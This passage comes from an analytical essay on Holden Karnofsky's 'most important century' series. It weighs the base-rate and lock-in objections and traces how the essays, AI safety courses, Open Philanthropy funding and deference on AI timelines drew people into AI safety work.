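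That objection is fair to much of the series, but not to one passage in the essay on the burden of proof. Karnofsky wrote that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and begun to explore the solar system. He therefore thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation gets started in the next 10,000 years, which averages about 1 in 1,000 per century. He conceded that this was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, and that evidence specific to AI would have to account for the difference.

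His point about economic growth is weaker as he wrote it, because he never explained why a fast-growing century should be more likely to be the decisive one. MacAskill did explain this, and considered it the strongest argument against his own position. If the future depends on how people handle particular inventions, they are more likely to come across those inventions while technology is advancing quickly. And, as the series itself argued, growth this fast cannot last another 10,000 years.

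So fast growth can last for at most about 100 of the 10,000,000 centuries, or one in 100,000. If there is only a 10% chance that the decisive century is one of those 100, each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is 10,000 times the original figure and the same as Karnofsky's. The evidence about AI then has to supply a factor of about 180, which is still demanding, but a careful argument might be enough.

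One commenter wanted to go further and count only the centuries of rapid growth so far, about three. That would give a very high prior, but it assumes that no later century will grow as fast, which nobody knows. A reader who raises the prior because growth is fast, and then also updates on Roodman's projection from the growth record, is partly counting the same evidence twice. Karnofsky did not rely much on growth, though. He told a sceptical reader that from economic trends alone he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at maybe 5–10%.

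MacAskill thought people should also greatly raise their estimate of the present's importance because everyone still lives on one planet. Any given sum of money is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else immediately. But this will probably also be true in 2200, and perhaps for thousands of years after that. Such facts are evidence that the next few centuries or millennia are unusually important, but they give little reason to single out any one century within that period.

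He also had a reason to expect the most important century to come later. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how to reduce the risk of extinction. That person would have done more good by passing money down to us than by spending it. If knowledge keeps improving, people today are in the same position relative to later generations.

The same gap explains a line that baffled Becker-Kahn. Karnofsky wrote that "in the scheme of things" his view was the same as one on which humanity starts to spread through the galaxy only after 100,000 years. That is a puzzling thing to say in defense of a thesis about this century, since 100,000 years is a thousand centuries. A commenter replied that Karnofsky was arguing that every view of the future is wild, in response to people who thought his own made the present too special. I think the commenter read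 Karnofsky correctly, but that argument leaves open which of the next thousand centuries is the most important.

### Vivid detail and strange claims

PASTA, digital people, misaligned AI and a settled galaxy make the series memorable, but Becker-Kahn worried that they also make it more convincing than it should be. People tend to commit the conjunction fallacy, finding a detailed story more plausible than a bare one even though every extra thing that has to be true makes the story less probable.

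The objection that each added detail makes a forecast less probable applies to only some of the details. Digital people and misaligned AI are alternatives. Either could displace humans as the main force in world events, so including both raises the probability of displacement. But the technology must arrive, humans must be displaced, and the resulting civilisation must last. Karnofsky multiplied the probabilities of these steps, which reduced his estimate from two-thirds to one-sixth. Readers who remember the scenarios but never reached the essay with the numbers are at greater risk of overestimating the probability.

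The critique also objected to how often Karnofsky called his own thesis wild, wacky or like science fiction. On this view, saying "this will sound crazy" weakens readers' doubts before the argument begins, and it can make belief feel exciting, particularly to young people looking for purpose. That seems right about the effect, but leaving out the strangeness would have hidden the best reason to doubt the thesis.

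The critique also opened by mocking Karnofsky for claiming to have examined strange possibilities "with as much rigor as possible". A commenter pointed out that on Cold Takes the phrase describes a mindset Karnofsky had developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, not the blog posts. Becker-Kahn called the wording a fair paraphrase, since Karnofsky went on to say he had invested a lot in examining the thesis. Becker-Kahn also suspected Karnofsky of wanting credit for rigour while keeping the excuse that these were only blog posts.

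Other readers defended Karnofsky on the grounds that the essays were informal, and one wanted Becker-Kahn to build the best version of the argument before attacking it. Another replied that Karnofsky was responsible for setting out the case clearly because he was asking people to raise their probability from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5. The informal format is a weak defence because Karnofsky's site presented the series as the core of his writing on AI.

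Becker-Kahn also borrowed a point from the economist Philip Trammell about long chains of loose inferences. If an argument has ten steps and a tenth of the remaining readers give up at each, only about 35% will accept the conclusion. Believers can still truthfully tell each sceptic that nearly everyone who considered the step they reject accepted it. But most readers have rejected the argument as a whole, which is evidence against it even if no single objection looks strong.

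### What is left if the title is wrong

On the page that sets out his two meanings of "most important century", Karnofsky explained that he had chosen the phrase mainly "as a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be". He would still think the general idea "importantly right" even if something more remarkable happened 5 billion years from now and made the title false. Becker-Kahn found this exasperating because Karnofsky kept using the phrase seriously, yet could tell any critic who challenged its literal meaning that he had never meant it so exactly.

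An earlier essay, *Why this isn't the most important century*, written for a blogging prize in July 2022, disputed the claim in Karnofsky's title. It argued that powerful technology this century does not mean later centuries will matter less, and that every century since the Enlightenment could have been called the most important so far. It also argued that saying no later century will ever surpass this one is prophecy. The essay still agreed with Karnofsky that people should be vigilant.

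One reply was that the title is a tautology, because whatever a person should be attending to now is most important to them. Someone asked in 200 years would therefore be right to name the 23rd century. This reading makes the title true but trivial, and it does not support Karnofsky's stronger meaning, which covers all intelligent life in the galaxy and can be true of only one century.

Another commenter proposed dropping the words "most important" and claiming instead that humanity will probably face a high risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe in roughly this century, while also developing the technology to remove almost all such risks. The period of high risk would then be short, though the commenter admitted that it is a leap to predict that no new risks will appear afterwards.

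This claim is better to argue about because it doesn't require ranking centuries, but it differs from Karnofsky's. MacAskill separates the "Time of Perils" view, on which the risk of extinction is unusually high for now, from the "Value Lock-In" view, on which some technology lets whoever is in charge fix their values indefinitely. The commenter defended the Time of Perils view, while Karnofsky's stronger meaning depends on Value Lock-In. The Time of Perils view also has conditions. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, and if nobody can reduce the risk, the view gives no guidance on what to do.

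A viewer of an animated version of Karnofsky's argument asked whether our choices would change if this were only the 17th most important century. On MacAskill's view, they wouldn't if the other 16 are all in the past. If those centuries are still to come and we can pass money on to them, it may be better to save, because a fund earning a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The savings would be useless if humanity went extinct first, and MacAskill accounts for the yearly chance of extinction separately, as a discount on the future. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within decades can therefore reject the claim that this century ranks first and still have good reason to spend now.

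The base-rate objection is therefore a strong one against the title but barely affects the AI forecasts. Davidson's starting estimate for 2100 was 20%, before considering any details of AI. Applying Karnofsky's two 50% steps to that estimate gives 10% for the weaker meaning and 5% for the stronger. The 1 in 10,000,000 figure no longer appears because those steps now contain the extraordinary part of the thesis, especially the idea that what happens this century could stay fixed for billions of years.

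The series offers the least support for its claims about lock-in. Two months after it ended, Karnofsky (2021) called his treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* and acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it. The collected edition on Cold Takes includes the post as an appendix. The idea remained disputed. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* also relied on it, and Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) listed the view that societies are malleable early on and rigid later among the book's contentious claims.

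This weakness matters to donors who put AI above every other cause because they think it will determine how the next billion years go. Their case relies on lock-in, the part of the argument that Karnofsky himself called weak. Donors who compare AI risk with bed nets for the sake of people alive today can ignore lock-in. They need to know how likely a catastrophe is in the next few decades and whether money can make it less likely.

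## How the essays were used to draw people into AI safety

A reader could decide to work on AI risk even if they rejected the claim that this is the most important century. Getting a job in the field then took several more steps, and people other than Karnofsky organised most of them. Students took courses, 80,000 Hours gave careers advice, and Open Philanthropy paid some people to change careers. Karnofsky's essays were clearly used in some of these steps but very little in others.

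### Meeting the essays

Karnofsky offered the series as separate blog posts, a short summary, a collected edition and audio recordings. His landing page also linked to podcasts in which he outlined the argument.

Rob Wiblin split his 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Holden Karnofsky into two parts. The first covers the case for the most important century. Much of the second, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, is about what someone early in their career should do if they already accept that case. Karnofsky's employer funded 80,000 Hours at the time.

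In the same conversation, Karnofsky argued against putting much effort into the search for "cause X", an unnoticed moral problem that might matter more than all the known ones. He compared the search to drawing causes from an urn. If the first few each offered a chance to help 10% of the people alive, it might make sense to keep drawing. But if one of them will settle what kind of civilisation fills the galaxy, another draw is much less likely to beat it. He admitted that he had no proof and did not want the search to stop altogether, but he would rather have inventive people look for overlooked considerations within the cause they already had. This was direct advice on the movement's priorities, and it relied on the idea of lock-in, which he described as a weak point a few months later.

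The series eventually became one introduction to AI safety among many. *What are some other introductions to AI safety?*, a reading list from 2025 or later on the website AISafety.info, has six top recommendations, none of them by Karnofsky. It includes the summary of the series under "longer introductions", in the same entry as three of the Implications essays.

### Courses and reading groups

The free introductory programme in effective altruism follows *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*. Its eight chapters cover the movement's tools for thinking and some arguments about which global problems are most pressing. People who wanted to learn more about AI could take a specialised course, and several of those courses assigned Karnofsky's writing.

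The best-documented example is AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that Cambridge's effective altruism group began in 2021. It had 168 participants and 28 facilitators that summer, while the essays were still coming out. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) sets out the readings for the next round, which ran from January to March 2022. Participants spent about eight weeks on the readings, discussed them in groups of four to six, and finished with a project. The organisers paid each facilitator $1,000.

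The syllabus listed four core readings for the first week, with an estimated total reading time of 80 minutes. The longest, at 30 minutes, was Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's biological anchors method.

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* kept the essay as core reading in late 2022. Ngo, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, introduced it as a summary of the most comprehensive report on when AGI might arrive. But he told participants that most of the course did not depend on strong claims about timing, and asked them not to spend too much of the discussion on the essay. The curriculum also listed Cotra's guest essay from the series as further reading, and explained PASTA in a note for readers who might confuse it with AGI.

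Students on this course therefore mainly read Karnofsky's explanation of Cotra's forecast. They could complete the core reading on timelines without deciding whether this was the most important century, so objections to that claim hardly affected what they learned from him.

Student groups borrowed from the same material. Columbia University's effective altruism group, CUEA, ran an AI safety reading group with a syllabus from 2022 or later. The syllabus required the biological anchors essay in the first week and made the summary of the series and *AI Timelines* optional. *AI Writeup Part 1*, by a University of Virginia student named Sophia, describes a semester of reading and discussion drawn mainly from Ngo's 2022 syllabus. By October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, was pointing organisers to the Cambridge syllabuses on alignment and governance. Essays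 on the main reading list could therefore reach students who never enrolled in the main course.

The course team later left Cambridge Effective Altruism and set up its own non-profit, BlueDot Impact. Its *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* invited people to join the round that began in February 2023. The organisers most wanted applicants who could go into technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected a quarter to half of participants to have other backgrounds. BlueDot Impact says it had 400 participants in its 2022 course and trained 900 people in 2023, by which time it also taught AI governance and biosecurity.

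A follow-up that drew on a 2024 survey found that 123 graduates of the 2022 alignment course, or 37% of the cohort, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 participants when the course began. The organisers, judging their own programme, estimated that 20 of the 123 would not have been in the field without the course, and that it had helped another 85 find good opportunities or do better work. Karnofsky's essay made up only half an hour of roughly 14 hours of preparation, so its share of the credit is unknown and may be very small.

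A separate course on AI governance began with an 11-week online programme. Its organiser announced it in *AI Governance Course* as the first introduction to the field that could reach large numbers of people. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) reproduces a later reading list, which had three pieces by Karnofsky, none from the 2021 series. The list has "AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure" in the third week, "Racing through a minefield" in the fifth and his essay on what AI companies can do in the seventh.

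All three essays belong to the Implications series. In the first week, the same students read an explanation of how ChatGPT works, so they probably needed less persuading that transformative AI might arrive within decades and had more use for essays about what to do.

The 2021 essays were still used in more advanced training. The strategy reading list at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, opens with Karnofsky's essay defining PASTA. MATS expects its scholars to have taken the alignment course already, so they are no longer newcomers to the field when they reach this list.

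### From vigilance to a list of jobs

Karnofsky ended the series by asking readers to be vigilant because he did not know which actions would help. For readers who were convinced but had no obvious job to apply for, he recommended building an "aptitude", a kind of work they could become very good at and carry from one cause to another.

The usual advice in effective altruism was to aim for a particular job, or to look for work in the highest-ranked cause and, if that failed, in the next one down. Karnofsky thought this was good advice but hard to follow, because most people guess wrongly about where they will be in ten years and many change causes. An aptitude is easier to test. For example, after someone has worked in government for a year, their colleagues can tell them whether they are moving up or stalling, even if those colleagues don't share their views about AI.

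He illustrated the difference with two project managers. One hopes to gain the skills for a job at an effective altruist organisation, while the other only wants to find out whether they are good at project management and to get better at it. In his example, the second manager's approach is more useful, because twenty years later the effective altruist organisations do not need project managers, but an AI lab has a different job that nobody had foreseen and that requires many of the same skills.

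Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that employers want incredible people far more than great ones, and great people far more than good ones. He usually expected this difference in ability to matter at least as much as the choice of cause. People who excel also meet others who excel, and AI companies want impressive people on their boards even if they have spent their careers elsewhere.

The aptitudes he listed were broad:

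- running and building organisations
- research
- communicating ideas to large audiences
- software engineering
- information security
- academia
- political and bureaucratic work
- entrepreneurship
- community building

Someone whose work had nothing to do with the long-term future could still prepare to switch. Karnofsky imagined a person comfortable in a good career who hears that a strange organisation needs exactly their skills, at a much lower salary and perhaps in another city. To accept, they would need savings, the right frame of mind and enough friends among longtermists not to feel lost. He thought a respected professional who was ready to move at any moment would probably do more good than someone struggling to keep a job that effective altruists admired.

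This advice suited a movement that had attracted people before it had work for them. Karnofsky compared longtermism to a young organisation that does not yet know what it is doing and so should not yet hire many people. He had struggled with when to hire at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. If new recruits meanwhile got good at something elsewhere, the movement could grow without having to manage them.

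By February 2023, Karnofsky was naming specific jobs. He now argued that the biggest opportunities came from full-time work, because people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else. The table lists these jobs, with the closest aptitude from 2021 in the last column.

| Job in 2023 | What it required | Closest aptitude in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and engineering | Technical ability, though not necessarily in AI | Research, software engineering |
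| Information security | Expertise, or willingness to start in a junior role | Information security |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Open to generalists | Running and building organisations |
| Government and think tanks | Open to generalists, but slow to have an effect | Political and bureaucratic work |
| Politics, such as campaigns | A clear view of which politicians to help | Political and bureaucratic work |
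| Forecasting | A strong track record | None |
| Helping other people into useful jobs | Open to generalists | Community building |
| Projects with little guidance, such as developing safety standards | Ability to work with almost no direction | Entrepreneurship |

Most of the jobs correspond to earlier advice, so a reader who had followed that advice since 2021 would not have had to start again. But Karnofsky could now say what each job was for. He hoped to reduce the risk through alignment research, standards that every dangerous AI project would have to meet, AI companies that were both careful and successful, and strong security.

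For example, Karnofsky thought people worried about AI were giving security too little attention. A careful company might take its time making a powerful system safe, but that would achieve little if somebody stole the system and deployed it recklessly. Protecting it from well-resourced spies or hackers could take measures well beyond normal commercial practice. Karnofsky also disagreed with those who believed companies could solve the main problems just by hiring from the existing security industry.

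Karnofsky was more cautious about other jobs at AI companies, which he called debatable and tricky. A company has to compete hard to stay among the leaders but also hold back to be careful, and it may not manage both. His wife's position at Anthropic was another reason for readers to judge this part of the advice for themselves.

In the list, Karnofsky also suggested that people who could not change jobs yet talk to friends and colleagues about the risks, meet people who did the work, and keep their options open. He saw few obvious places to donate. He expected the list to change a lot from year to year, and he told readers to "jog, don't sprint". He warned that full-time work could do harm as well as good, and advised anyone taking one of these jobs to form their own view of the risks or find an organisation whose leaders they trusted.

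### Money for people starting out

Open Philanthropy could pay people to follow this kind of advice. Claire Zabel led its team for getting more people to work on longtermist projects. The team committed about $17 million in 2019 and $26 million in 2020, before the series, and about $60 million in 2021. Zabel thought that dedicated people's time had become scarcer than money. Scholarships cost more per career change than paying 80,000 Hours' advisers, but they took up less of dedicated people's time.

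The most generous offer to individuals was the Century Fellowship. It lasted two years and supported people early in their careers who wanted to work on challenges of this century that could affect the long-term future. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, fellows received at least $100,000 a year, plus $10,000 for personal development and, in the United States, $14,050 for health insurance. They could also get seed money for a new organisation, including pay for up to five full-time collaborators.

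Open Philanthropy selected Century Fellows for their career stage, commitment to high-impact work, aptitude and ambition. It gave more weight to the applicants themselves than to their plans because it expected most plans to change a lot. This resembles Karnofsky's advice to invest in ability before settling on a job. The shared word "century" is not evidence that the essays led to the fellowship, which also covered pandemics and other risks.

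Open Philanthropy recommended $1,889,027 over two years for the eight fellows in the 2022 cohort, one of whom had funding from another programme, the Atlas Fellowship. Much of the money went towards further recruitment. Five fellows said they planned to find, train or organise other people. Julia Karbing, for example, was starting the AI Safety Hub to build the field, and Olivia Jimenez had been doing outreach at technical universities. Others went into research. At METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Hjalmar Wijk later led work on which abilities pose the greatest risks.

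The fellowship closed to new applicants in September 2023. Open Philanthropy had concluded that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, almost always made more sense, and it planned to keep funding people early in their careers in other ways.

One way was a scholarship scheme for people starting work or study related to the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2022) records about $4.83 million for it over two years, recommended in February 2022. The total is an estimate because tuition fees and exchange rates could change. Karnofsky's list of jobs pointed readers interested in government to another scheme, Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowships.

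Open Philanthropy also paid the students who ran university groups. Bergal and Zabel said in the summer of 2022 that a new fellowship would cover organisers at any university, whether their group focused on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality or AI safety. They had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers they had evaluated directly.

Bergal wanted organisers who cared about the truth and about the group, understood their subject or knew the gaps in their understanding, and would not put people off. She was less excited about ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas, because they could misrepresent those ideas to more people. She also preferred a small core of members who had serious discussions to a group that focused mostly on attracting more people.

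Zabel worried that higher pay would attract people who did not share Open Philanthropy's goals and might look frivolous. She was willing to accept some of this risk because group quality varied so much. If raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour increased the chance of getting a very strong group instead of a median one by five percentage points, she thought it would be worth the money. Bergal added that they might have set their standard for organisers too high, which would turn away useful people, or too low, in which case weak organisers might drive off the most promising students.

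### Recruiting through effective altruism or directly

Bergal and Zabel also wanted to try groups that recruited people to AI safety without first introducing them to effective altruism. Most people already working on longtermist projects had arrived through philosophical arguments about how to do the most good, so they naturally repeated those arguments to others. Zabel doubted that anyone who had just heard a convincing account of AI risk would choose those arguments as the best way to recruit. Most people already think human extinction would be terrible, and if it could plausibly happen within a hundred years, they don't need a special philosophy to want to prevent it.

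There was also a practical case for separate AI safety groups. People associate effective altruism with global poverty and cost-effectiveness, so they may be puzzled when an effective altruism group pays students well. They tend to compare an AI safety group with the technology industry, where high pay is normal. Either kind of group could use Karnofsky's essays, because his forecasts about AI do not depend on effective altruism's way of comparing causes.

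The question became more pressing after FTX collapsed, AI advanced quickly and concern about its risks became more respectable. In March 2023, Alexander Berger invited a small working group to discuss it. The members came from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, and included MacAskill. They met only twice, partly because they had trouble identifying disagreements that would affect what anyone did.

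Eight people then filled in an anonymous survey. One question was how far the movement should shift its outreach from effective altruism towards particular causes, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 meant no change. All but one of the answers were between 6 and 8, and the other was a 3. The consensus was that the Centre for Effective Altruism should replace one of its three annual conferences with one about AI or existential risk, at least as an experiment. Seven of the eight supported generous funding for promising efforts to build an AI safety community. Nearly all also wanted funders to keep paying organisers of effective altruism groups.

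Six of the eight respondents to the survey also agreed that a significant share of effective altruist outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk.

The group had no power to decide anything. Zabel's team expected to move a larger share of its spending into fields such as AI safety, but it had started doing so independently. An organiser at EA NYC, New York's effective altruism group, feared that funders would build new organisations and let established ones decline, even though the established ones already knew how to run events and guide newcomers.

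The choice also affects how researchers can measure the influence of the series. A student who goes straight into AI safety may never join effective altruism or answer its surveys. If the essays were most persuasive to such students, they could have brought more people into the field without changing how effective altruists ranked their causes.

### What recruits said had influenced them

From September to November 2020, shortly before the series appeared, Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had drawn them in. Eli Rose reported on the survey in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good through longtermist work, and only those invited could take part. No question received more than 217 answers.

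The survey first asked respondents to name the four things that had most increased the good they could expect to do. About half of the answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or related communities. The rest included supportive families and a naturally open mind. Respondents then rated 34 specific influences. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and discussion forums 10–20%.

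This gives a baseline for how much writing could influence people before Karnofsky's series existed. The works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer were among the strongest influences, alongside 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some authors appeared to have had as much effect as whole organisations, so a widely read set of essays could plausibly bring people into the field. Personal contact also mattered. When one question included conversations with specific people, those conversations received about 30% of the credit and written works about 15%.

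Rose warned that these were mainly success stories. The survey reached few people who had started towards longtermist work and then turned away, or who had joined very recently. Most of the influences it recorded were probably from 2015 to 2018. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, so someone who discovered the series as a student in 2021 might not do comparable work for several years.

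A survey of 80,000 Hours' users in 2022, a year after the series, drew on a much wider public. 80,000 Hours promoted the survey through its newsletter, podcast and website, on the Effective Altruism Forum, and with social media advertisements. It also emailed people it had advised and people who had said it helped them find a job or change their plans, so many respondents already had reason to think well of the organisation.

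When asked which problems were most pressing, 59% of respondents chose AI safety and policy, 49% chose climate change and 47% chose poverty and health (they could choose several). Among resources connected with effective altruism, 61% named 80,000 Hours itself as the most influential on their careers. The survey also asked which organisations, people or books had shaped respondents' plans, but the written summary gives no figure for Karnofsky or the series. The 2020 survey predates the series. Neither survey can therefore show how many people the essays recruited.

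In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds (2023) described joining the Cambridge course as a participant in 2021 and receiving offers to facilitate it for pay in 2022 and 2023. Reynolds considered the essay *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* the best reply to people who doubt that transformative AI will arrive this century. Reynolds also quoted Cold Takes on the need to help people understand the challenges of AI, and gave this as one reason for writing about the course. Recommending the essay for persuading others does not show that it led Reynolds to take the course.

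## Whether tentative forecasts became a movement consensus

Karnofsky offered his forecasts as rough judgements, and courses then taught them to people who were new to AI. Some critics believe that his caution was lost as the forecasts spread. In their view, newcomers adopted the conclusion because people they respected held it, while sceptics kept quiet because objecting was tedious or might cost them funding. Others then took the lack of objections as a sign that the argument was sound, so it could seem that everyone believed a forecast few people had checked.

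This account combines complaints from several people, and parts of it could be true without the rest. Readers may have agreed with Karnofsky because his arguments convinced them, and potential critics may have been busy. Nobody seems to have surveyed newcomers' beliefs before and after they read the essays, so most of the evidence is testimony.

### How the caveats fell away

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky acknowledged that his claims lacked the kind of robust expert consensus that supports acting on climate change. He doubted that any job or credential made someone an expert on when transformative AI would arrive. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and philosophy, and he thought answering it was more like predicting an election than doing academic political science.

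AI researchers had given similar dates in a survey, with even odds by about 2060, but Karnofsky saw signs that they had not thought very hard about the question. He compared relying on them alone to relying on oil companies to forecast climate change. He also noted that the minority who were asked a slightly different question gave much later dates. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* puts more weight on such answers, and reports that the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

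Some of the deference predated the essays. Karnofsky recalled that he and his colleagues had mostly or perhaps entirely picked up the arguments from other people. He added in a footnote that, on many factual points, they relied on their impressions of what people who had thought a lot about the topic believed.

In 2016 Karnofsky named the technical advisers he talked to most about AI: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were fairly junior, that they did not represent AI researchers in general, and that relying on them too heavily carried risks. (A commenter quoted the passage in a discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).) Karnofsky already put the chance of advanced AI by 2036 at more than 10% in 2016, the same figure he gave in 2021. His early estimate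 may have been a good guess that the technical reports confirmed, or it may have influenced how he read them.

People reported less of the uncertainty as the forecasts spread. Cotra thought that probabilities from about 2% to 45% might be defensible for 2036, and that a plausible median could fall anywhere between about 2040 and 2090. Karnofsky's summary table gave one figure per date. In conversations about AI timelines, people often gave a single year without mentioning where it came from.

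*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* criticised this lack of explanation, though it found his odds reasonable. Simon and Vasco, who wrote it, wanted Karnofsky to state how much weight he gave each source, and noted that six of the nine in-depth pieces in his table came from Open Philanthropy. When they fitted curves to the three sources with numerical forecasts, they got between 11% and 42% for 2060, compared with his 50%. They thought the curves were less reliable for that year than for 2036 or 2100. After seeing an earlier version of their analysis, Karnofsky added a footnote saying that one of the reports had not had an outside review.

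Even without the caveats, Karnofsky's dates were not especially bold for his audience. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2055 on the day he published his forecast, and 2040 by the following May. If people in the movement were repeating one another's forecasts, many were repeating dates earlier than his.

### Whom newcomers trusted

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make everyone too confident.

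Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to transformative AI by some date, and decides that a well-informed person's agreement should double the odds. Five friends then say they expect it. If each friend reached that view independently, the odds should rise 32-fold, which gives a probability of 78%. If all five are repeating Cotra's report, the odds should double only once, which gives 18%.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related forum, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The survey had 91 responses from October 2022. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, and each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Karnofsky was in the next group, with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo.

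Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano into an Open Philanthropy cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. They were three of the six most common answers, which supports the suspicion that many forecasts had a common origin. But the respondents were volunteers, and *Deference on AI timelines* warns that they were probably not typical even of forum users. Some may also have claimed to rely on their own judgement because it sounds better. One reader of the results admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had largely shaped their own view, though they would have given both methods less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

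The survey suggests that Cotra was a more important authority on AI timelines than Karnofsky. However, it cannot separate his influence from hers, because respondents who learned her method from his summary, as students on the main AI safety course did, might well have answered "Cotra".

Clarke did not count it as deference when someone changed their mind because an argument convinced them. By this definition many of Karnofsky's readers were not deferring, since he gave them reasons as well as numbers. But a commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* thought technical reasons could hide deference. People usually hear only the arguments that somebody chose to pass on. A newcomer who cannot check how much computing power a brain uses may trust the author while feeling that they have weighed the evidence.

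Becker-Kahn gives the most direct testimony about the series, having joined the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about two years before publishing the 2023 critique. At an introductory meeting, the new scholars had permission to read and discuss some of Karnofsky's drafts. Becker-Kahn was incredulous that the others, who seemed very clever and were now technically members of Oxford's philosophy department, appeared to be "totally buying into" an unusual worldview on the basis of loose and informal arguments.

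This is one person's memory of one discussion. Becker-Kahn did not report what the others said, or whether they had already encountered the arguments elsewhere. People who apply to an institute that studies the future of humanity are also more likely than most to take such ideas seriously. Becker-Kahn was unsure whether "deference" was the right word, because the authors' expertise and track record could not fully explain how readily people agreed. The improbability of the claims seemed to be part of the appeal, since it is flattering to belong to a group that has noticed something urgent that other clever people missed.

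Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at the same institute, described a similar problem involving Yudkowsky, who by 2022 was writing that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel accepted that people who know little about AI should give some weight to the views of someone who has studied it for years. But based on his own impression and some anecdotes, he worried that a few highly visible people were frightening others more than the evidence justified, directly or through "deference cascades", in which a belief passes from one trusting person to the next. He was especially concerned about newcomers, who may be more inclined to defer to famous figures and may not know how much opinions vary.

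Garfinkel suggested looking at Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would cause extinction by default. In 2001 he had expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admitted he had picked out the bad predictions. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who was smart and had spent a long time thinking about AI risk.

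Garfinkel's argument applies only partly to Karnofsky, who gave wide ranges where Yudkowsky was nearly certain. But Karnofsky helped run the movement's largest funder, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to agree with him that was unrelated to his forecasting record.

### Why sceptics might keep quiet

A group can look unanimous because the people who disagreed have left. Becker-Kahn used Trammell's point about long arguments to explain this. The minority who accept every step of a long argument are the most likely to join a reading group, look for work in AI safety and write about it. Most of the others do something else, so a newcomer meets believers who have a reply to every objection and rarely meets the larger number who were unconvinced.

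Trammell thought it was informative that so many people had not bothered to engage. How informative it is depends on why they stopped. Someone who thought hard about a late step in the argument and rejected it provides better evidence than someone who stopped reading at the first mention of a galaxy-wide civilisation.

Becker-Kahn argued that criticizing a vague claim is also a lot of work, because the critic first has to make it precise, as MacAskill did with Parfit's remark about the hinge of history. Few people want to do that for an argument they find unconvincing, and their criticism may have to be more rigorous than the original. Meanwhile, the idea gains credibility because people keep writing about it and nobody objects. In replies to commenters, Becker-Kahn added that Karnofsky had not written the essays in a way that invited clear criticism, although Karnofsky had presented this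 as one of his main aims.

Some people were afraid of losing money. The best evidence comes from a dispute about the wider field. In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written, and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. More than 20 people reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. The version they released was the 28th.

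Some senior scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might be unable to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this was true, but the belief alone could keep people quiet. Many effective altruists privately thanked them for a paper that they themselves would not have dared to write. Some who agreed with its arguments asked not to be named.

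Cremer and Kemp also described readers who disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry about what had happened and would be excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The dispute was not about Karnofsky's essays. It makes it plausible that some people kept their doubts about the series to themselves, but it is not evidence that any particular person did.

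Becker-Kahn, however, published a harsh criticism of one of Open Philanthropy's leaders and disclosed in the acknowledgements that Open Philanthropy had supported some of the work. Its funding therefore did not prevent this criticism, but there is no way to count the critics who gave up before publishing anything.

### Disagreement in public

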